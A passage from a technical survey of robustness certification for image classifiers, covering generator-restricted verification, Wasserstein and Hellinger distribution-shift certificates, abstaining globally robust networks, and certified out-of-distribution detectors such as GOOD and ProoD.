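*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) presents GCERT, which extends the idea to changes such as weather and artistic style. GCERT finds an image's latent code, picks a direction that produces the desired change, and passes the resulting line of codes to an existing verifier. Its guarantee is sound only if the verifier is sound and the line contains the codes of all the intended images.

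Recent work verifies other kinds of systems. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides a latent space into convex regions and verifies a driving controller over each region. It covers brightness changes or motion blur by building the latent space from images altered in those ways. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) applies formal verification to networks that transmit the meaning of a message over a noisy channel.

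### Counterexamples that look like noise

A generator can also restrict a verifier to realistic inputs. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) placed a decoder in front of the network under test, so the tools considered only images the decoder could produce. The researchers tested rules meant to hold for all inputs, such as that a Fashion-MNIST network should rank "sandal" above "shirt" whenever it labels an image a sneaker.

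They ran four attacks and three verifiers on 20 rules, with and without the decoder. To judge how realistic a counterexample was, they rebuilt it with a larger generative model and measured how similar the two were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. Without the decoder, the attacks' counterexamples looked like random noise, and the verifiers' had larger blocks but no recognisable content.

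Toledo and colleagues do not report what share of the counterexamples were unrealistic. Their closest evidence is a test on DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. Counterexamples that an attack found without a generator scored at most 0.11, while those found with one scored at least 0.42. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same pattern on MNIST, where counterexamples to a global rule were often random noise until an autoencoder restricted the inputs.

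These results concern rules over the whole input space, which consists mostly of images that look like random noise. But if a verifier searches only within a small distance of a photograph, any counterexample it finds will still look like the photograph. Whether an unrealistic counterexample matters also depends on where the inputs come from. Toledo and colleagues regard it as a false alarm that wastes a developer's time, which is reasonable if the inputs come from a camera. If an attacker can submit any image, the off-manifold inputs that the decoder excludes are the ones to worry about.

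### What the generator leaves out

Restricting the inputs to images a generator can produce makes rules easier to prove, and a poor generator makes them easier still. With the decoder, one verifier completed 25 proofs over five runs of the 20 clothing rules, some of which no tool could have proved for all possible images. But that decoder had a single hidden layer of 24 units and generated each image from two numbers, so the proofs cover only a small, simple family of clothing images.

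The choice of generator also changed the drone results. Over five runs of ten rules, the attack found a violation every time without a generator, 28 times with one kind of generator and 9 times with another. The lower count could mean that the second generator excluded more unrealistic images or missed more valid ones.

Verifiers also need limits on the latent code. Toledo and colleagues keep each number in the code within c standard deviations of its mean. With c = 3 and two numbers, this range includes 99.5% of the codes the model would normally use. With 512 numbers, as in the drone models, it would include only about 25%. *VeriFlow* (2024) replaces the decoder with a flow model, which can both generate images and assign each one a probability density, so a verifier can concentrate on the most probable images.

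The guarantee also may not cover the user's original photograph, because a decoder reproduces it only approximately. A pixel certificate could in theory cover the difference, but the autoencoder that Shamir and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had reconstruction errors far larger than any current certified radius. Neither Mirman and colleagues nor Toledo and colleagues let an attacker perturb the generated images, so their proofs do not cover the blind-spot combination either.

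The most serious gap comes from the training data. A generator usually learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, and a decoder trained on MNIST has learned only from digits on black backgrounds. A proof over every image it can generate would probably cover no grey backgrounds, so it would miss the blind spot that Zhang and colleagues found. Developers can add brightened or faded images to the generator's training set, as the 2025 work on driving controllers does for brightness, but they have to think of that variation first.

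## Can a guarantee extend to inputs unlike the training data?

Certificates for contrast, rotation or generated images cover only the variation that developers list or collect in advance. A broader guarantee must be weaker in some other way. Some methods limit how far a classifier's average performance can fall when the inputs change, but don't protect individual inputs. Others guarantee something about individual inputs but let the classifier refuse to answer, or answer with low confidence.

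### Average loss under a limited shift

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, seek good average performance on every distribution of inputs that is close to the original one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of turning inputs from one distribution into inputs from the other:

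W(P, Q) = min over pairings of E[c(z, z′)]

A pairing matches inputs z from P with inputs z′ from Q, and c measures the change from z to z′. For images, c is the squared ℓ2 length of the change, or infinite if the true labels differ. The average of c is 0.25 if every image changes by 0.5, and also if one image in 100 changes by 5 and the rest stay the same.

The aim is to bound the largest average loss over all distributions P within distance ρ of the original distribution P₀. Searching over distributions is impractical, but a duality theorem reduces the problem to a separate search around each input. The attacker may change an input z₀ by any amount but pays a penalty γ for each unit of cost:

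φ(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀)]

The worst average loss within distance ρ then equals the smallest value of γρ + E[φ(z₀)] over all γ ≥ 0. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit an input moves. After the penalty γs², moving an input by s gains the attacker 2s − γs², which is largest at s = 1/γ, where the gain is 1/γ. With ρ = 0.25, the bound on the rise in average loss is 0.25γ + 1/γ. Its minimum is 1, at γ = 2, and moving every input by 0.5 produces that rise.

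To train a network, Sinha and colleagues fix γ and minimise the average of φ. If γ is large enough and the loss is smooth, the search around each input has a single peak, so gradient steps reliably find the worst change. PGD isn't guaranteed to find it. On MNIST, the chosen γ gave a single peak for 98% of the training images. Because the loss must be smooth, the network needs smooth units instead of ReLUs. A large γ also corresponds to a small ρ, so for larger attacks the method becomes a heuristic, like ordinary adversarial training.

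### From a sample to the population

The training set is only a sample, so the bound for the whole population needs an extra term. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

worst average loss ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) + εₙ(t)

for every ρ, every γ and every setting of the network's weights. The term εₙ(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows, but it is larger for more complex networks. In one version it grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights. A network with more weights than MNIST has training images already makes that ratio larger than 1, before the other constants come in.

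Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use. Their plots compare the certificate with the worst loss on test data but leave out the extra term εₙ(t). The curves therefore show that the main part of the bound was a good estimate, which is weaker than a proven guarantee for the population. The duality theorem also applies to a test set without the extra term, but then it covers only shifts of those test images.

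A bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. If a network mislabels an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that input is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the average loss is at most 0.1 under every shift within the limit, the network mislabels at most 0.1/0.69 ≈ 14% of inputs under any such shift. The theorem doesn't specify which inputs these are, so an attacker could target the same user's images every time.

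The blind-spot attack fooled a network of this kind on more than half of the contrast-shifted MNIST digits. This does not contradict the theorem, because the bound on the average loss rises with ρ, and the contrast shift alone has a squared length of about 6 for a typical digit.

### Bounding accuracy with a single noisy copy

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound accuracy directly and make no assumptions about the network. They add Gaussian noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, but label one noisy copy instead of taking a vote. If an input moves a distance s, the noise around its old position still overlaps with the noise around its new one. The probability of a correct label can therefore change by at most

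ψ(s) = erf(s / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function, which here rises from 0 towards 1. The curve flattens as s grows, so the average of ψ over all inputs is never more than ψ of the average distance. If the average ℓ2 change is at most ε, accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε).

With σ = 0.5, an average change of 0.1 can reduce accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and an average change of 0.5 by at most 38. The contrast shift on MNIST has a length of about 2.5, for which the bound on the drop is 99 points.

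An attacker with an average budget can change some images much more than others. Kumar and colleagues describe one who ignores images that the network already mislabels or that would need a large change, and attacks the most vulnerable ones. With an average budget of 0.1, this attacker could change 2% of the images by 5 each. The limit of 8 points still holds, but it does not protect the people who submitted those images. An ordinary certificate at radius 0.1 does protect a particular image, but not against a change of 5.

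The method can also apply the noise to colour, hue, or brightness and saturation, and measure distance in the parameters of that transformation. In one version for colour shifts, the classifier receives a single randomly chosen colour channel, rescaled so that its brightest value is 1. Like projection, this version gets an unlimited guarantee by discarding information. The rescaled channel stays the same when the strength of the red, green or blue light changes, so the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

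These distances are infinite for any change that the chosen transformation cannot produce. If even 1% of the new images differ from the old ones in some way other than colour, the colour certificate gives no bound. The distances used by Sinha et al. and Kumar et al. are also infinite if class frequencies change, because matching the two distributions would then require changing some labels.

### Hellinger certificates

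Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, can handle changes in how common each kind of input is. They use the Hellinger distance, which compares the probability densities p and q of the two distributions:

H(P, Q)² = ½ ∫ (√p(z) − √q(z))² dz

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. How far apart two inputs are plays no part, only how often each occurs. Let e be the classifier's error on the original distribution. If the new distribution is within Hellinger distance ρ, Weber and colleagues prove that its error is at most

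e + 2C · √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

where C = ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²), provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. For a classifier with 5% error and a shift of at most 0.1, the bound is 12.9%. This assumes that 5% is the exact error on the original population and that the distance really is at most 0.1. A version for finite test sets adds a margin for sampling error. The classifier can be of any kind.

The bound of 12.9% cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the inputs the classifier gets wrong grow from 5% to 12.9% of the total and nothing else changes, the Hellinger distance is exactly 0.1. A different shift at the same distance replaces about 2% of the inputs with inputs of an entirely new kind. Even if the classifier mislabels all of the new inputs, its error rises only to 6.9%.

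The theorem holds for any bounded loss, so the same formula can bound the fall in certified accuracy. For this purpose, an input counts as an error unless the classifier labels it correctly and certifies it at the stated radius. CHORD LiResNet, for example, has a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10. If its certified accuracy on the whole population were exactly 78.1%, a shift of at most 0.1 could not reduce it below about 65%.

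This is useful for blind spots that the original population contains but the training set underrepresents. Suppose pale digits make up one input in 1,000 and later become one in ten. The Hellinger distance is about 0.20, and a classifier that had 5% error before the change has at most 24% after it. But if every digit now has a grey background and none did before, the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the theorem gives no bound. The same happens when an attacker moves every input off the data manifold. Wasserstein certificates can still cover small changes of this kind.

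Weber and colleagues computed useful error bounds for large networks on ImageNet, which no earlier method had done. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of reviews, and the actual errors always stayed within the bounds. There was a clear gap between the errors and the bounds, partly because random changes rarely produce the worst case. On simple synthetic data, their bounds were tighter than those of Sinha and colleagues, which soon became too loose to be useful as the shift grew.

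### Who supplies the distance?

The user has to supply the distance in each of these theorems. This may be practical for a change in class frequencies. A hospital, for example, might know from its records how common a disease is. If two equally common classes become 60% and 40% of the inputs, the Hellinger distance is 0.07. If the images themselves change, the user could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled examples, but Weber and colleagues call this "largely an open problem".

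Kumar and colleagues' distance is easier to interpret, since an engineer might know how much a camera's colour balance drifts. With an attacker, the average change is an assumption about the attacker's behaviour, like ε in an ordinary threat model. If a certificate covers a shift of 0.1 and the real shift is 0.5, the certificate is still true but no longer applies, and the classifier's output does not show this.

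### Treating sampling error as part of the shift

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test images late in training even as they become more robust on training images, a problem known as robust overfitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that training against Wasserstein shifts also leads to robust overfitting. They attribute it to the difference between the training sample and the population.

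Their method protects against a shift in two steps. The attacker first moves the training distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε and then reweights the result by a K-L divergence of up to γ. In practice, training attacks each image and gives more weight to those with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss on n training examples is an upper bound on the average loss over the population, with probability at least

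1 − e^(−γn) · (4/δ)^m

Here m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs, and δ is ε divided by one more than the greatest distance between two inputs.

The guarantee is meaningful only if γn is larger than m · ln(4/δ). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may seem strong but argue that images have few intrinsic dimensions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. Their experiments still appear to be far from meeting it. With 50,000 images, γ = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the condition requires that fewer than about 900 balls cover every CIFAR-10 image. Two images in the same ball could differ by at most 8 of 255 levels at any pixel. Prach and Lampert estimate that a typical test image differs from its nearest training image by about 40 levels at some pixel, so nearly every image would need its own ball.

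The method reduced robust overfitting. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under a ten-step PGD attack, at its best point during training and at the end.

| Dataset | Training | Unattacked accuracy | Best under attack | Final under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 57.4% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
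| CIFAR-100 | Liu and colleagues | 56.7% | 29.0% | 23.1% |

The new method had higher accuracy under attack at the end of training, but ordinary adversarial training had a slightly higher peak. A developer who stops training at the right time would therefore gain no accuracy under attack by using the new method. All of the images come from the usual test sets, so the results do not show how well the method handles unfamiliar inputs.

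### Abstaining near every decision boundary

A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be robust at every point, because some inputs lie next to a decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) addresses this by letting the network abstain. It defines a classifier as globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, the classifier gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.

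The construction uses Lipschitz bounds. Let j be the predicted class, yᵢ the score of class i, and Kᵢ a bound on how fast that score can change. The network computes one extra score for abstaining:

max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε]

The extra score is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the predicted class's lead could shrink within distance ε. The network answers only if the predicted class's score, yⱼ, is higher than this. For example, suppose the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and both Lipschitz constants are 1. At ε = 0.3 the extra score is 2.2 + 2(0.3) = 2.8, so the network answers. At ε = 0.5 it is 3.2, so the network abstains.

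Every answer therefore comes with a certificate at radius ε. Using ε/2 in the formula makes the classifier globally robust at ε, because two inputs with different labels are then each more than ε/2 from the boundary. This property holds throughout the input space, including on random noise and on inputs from any future distribution, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between distributions.

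The check is also fast. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took about ten hours. But Cullen and colleagues point out that Lipschitz methods support fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii than smoothing.

Leino and colleagues write that the network would ideally abstain only on off-manifold inputs, but theirs also abstained on many ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, it would have labelled 77.0% of the test images correctly if it had never abstained, but it answered correctly on only 58.4%. It therefore abstained on about a quarter of the images it would have labelled correctly. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 99.0% and 95.7% at radius 0.3, and 97.0% and 62.8% at radius 1.58. Later networks of this type, such as CHORD LiResNet, do better but still reject many natural images.

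Some of these abstentions are unnecessary even with a perfect Lipschitz bound. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traces them to the corners of the decision boundary. The points at distance ε from a sharp corner form a curved surface, but a network built from ReLUs or similar units can bound the certified region only with flat pieces. Leino considers a cube of width ε opposite a corner where d flat boundaries meet at right angles. The network rejects the whole cube, although only the points within ε of the corner are too close.

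In two dimensions, 79% of the cube is too close to the boundary. In ten dimensions, only 0.25% is, and the network rejects some points more than three times as far away as required. A larger network can approximate the curve with more flat pieces. Leino also proves that functions with smooth curves can avoid the problem entirely, though training still has to find them.

### Certified low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

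A globally robust network may still classify inputs that have nothing to do with its task instead of abstaining. For example, a network trained on animal images might label static as "frog" and not abstain because the static is far from any decision boundary. Out-of-distribution detectors address this problem, often by rejecting inputs on which the classifier's confidence (its highest class probability) is low.

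Outlier exposure is a common way to train such a detector. The developer adds a large collection of unrelated images and trains the network to have low confidence on them. The detector works well until someone attacks it. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way on photographs of house numbers. Without an attack, the network was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random house number 97.3% of the time. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01, which is less than three of 255 levels, the figure fell to 0.0%.

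Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced GOOD, which provides an upper bound on confidence throughout an ℓ∞ ball around an unfamiliar image. Interval bound propagation gives the largest possible lead of each class's score over every other class's score, and these leads limit the class probabilities. With ten classes, if no score can lead another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, the highest possible confidence is

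1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹) ≈ 0.23

Training teaches the network to label the ordinary training images while minimising this kind of bound on a large collection of unrelated images. Chimpanzees are not among the CIFAR-10 classes. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD guaranteed that confidence would stay below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01, compared with 10% for complete uncertainty.

GOOD applies interval bounds to the whole classifier, which restricts its design and can reduce accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, separate the two jobs in a system called ProoD. A small certified network estimates the probability s(x) that an input belongs to the task, and an ordinary classifier of any design gives the class probabilities p(y | x). For K classes, the output is

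s(x) · p(y | x) + (1 − s(x)) / K

Even if an attacker pushes the classifier's own confidence to 1, the combined confidence cannot exceed s(x) + (1 − s(x))/K. With ten classes and a certified upper bound of 0.2 on s(x), the combined confidence is at most 0.28.

In the table, AUC is the probability that a random image from the task receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guaranteed AUC is a proven lower bound on that probability after an attacker has changed each unfamiliar image within the ℓ∞ limit.

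| Method | Task | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | ℓ∞ limit | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | MNIST | 98.7% | Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| GOOD | MNIST | 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| GOOD | SVHN | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | SVHN | 0.01 | 98.3% | 53.3% |
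| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | SVHN | 0.01 | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| ProoD | Nine ImageNet animal groups | 97.3% | Flowers | 0.01 | 96.9% | 57.5% |

Neither method used any of these unfamiliar datasets in training, so the guarantees extend to new kinds of images. ProoD also loses almost no accuracy. It and an ordinary network with the same design both labelled 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The guarantees are nevertheless much weaker than the ordinary detection results. A guaranteed AUC of 53.3% means that the attacked house number may get higher confidence than the task's own image almost half the time. Practical detection also requires a fixed threshold, and with one that accepts 95% of the task's own images, Meinke and colleagues found that no method they tested could usefully limit the share of attacked unfamiliar images that are also accepted.

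ProoD also prevents ReLU networks from becoming ever more confident as an input moves away from the origin. The last layer of its small network has only negative weights, so s(x) falls towards zero far from the data and the class probabilities become equal. But all seven results in the table are for images within the normal pixel range, where this long-distance guarantee helps little.

### Off-manifold inputs near natural images

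An unrelated photograph is off the data manifold of a digit classifier, so these detectors provide a guarantee for some off-manifold inputs. But most adversarial examples are made by slightly changing a natural image from the task, and the certificates of GOOD and ProoD do not cover inputs near those images.

Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave small changes to natural images out of their detector's guarantee, because a slightly noisy photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, and robustness around natural images usually reduces accuracy. Their detector can be combined with a robustly trained classifier, which improved detection in their tests. The classifier's own certificates would then have to cover those small changes.

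A detector also cannot guarantee low confidence throughout a ball around an unfamiliar image if the ball contains valid inputs, unless it rejects those inputs too. This may partly explain GOOD's weak guarantee for handwritten letters. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that even people cannot distinguish some letters, such as "i" and "l", from digits. GOOD's average confidence was only 27.1% on unaltered letters, compared with 98.4% on digits, but at a perturbation limit of 0.3 it could guarantee an AUC of only 3.3%. The strongest attack they tried reduced the AUC to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between those two figures.

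### Valid inputs in a blind spot

Either response from a detector can be a problem when an image is valid but unfamiliar, such as a digit on a grey background. If the detector accepts the image, it gives no protection against an attack on that digit, and if it rejects the image, the system loses an input that the classifier could have labelled correctly. Developers train detectors to accept ordinary digits and reject unrelated photographs. The grey digit resembles both in some ways, so this training does not determine whether the detector will accept it.

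In Zhang and colleagues' tests, embedding distance did not reliably separate the contrast-shifted digits from the originals. But a detector that examined the pixels directly could easily flag a grey background, because every training image has a black one. An unusual feature would be harder to detect if it changed few pixels, or if the unrelated training images did not help to distinguish it.

Abstention near the boundary handles this kind of blind spot more directly, because the danger is that a small change can alter the input's label. A globally robust network abstains on every such input, even if no one has recognised it as unfamiliar. However, it might also abstain on most of the valid inputs in a blind spot, as Wong and Kolter's network would have done with the shifted MNIST digits.

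Combining the two safeguards would cover more cases, since one rejects inputs close to a boundary and the other rejects inputs that look unrelated to the task. But the unusual seven that a network confidently mistakes for a one could still pass both, because it looks like a digit and may be far from any boundary.
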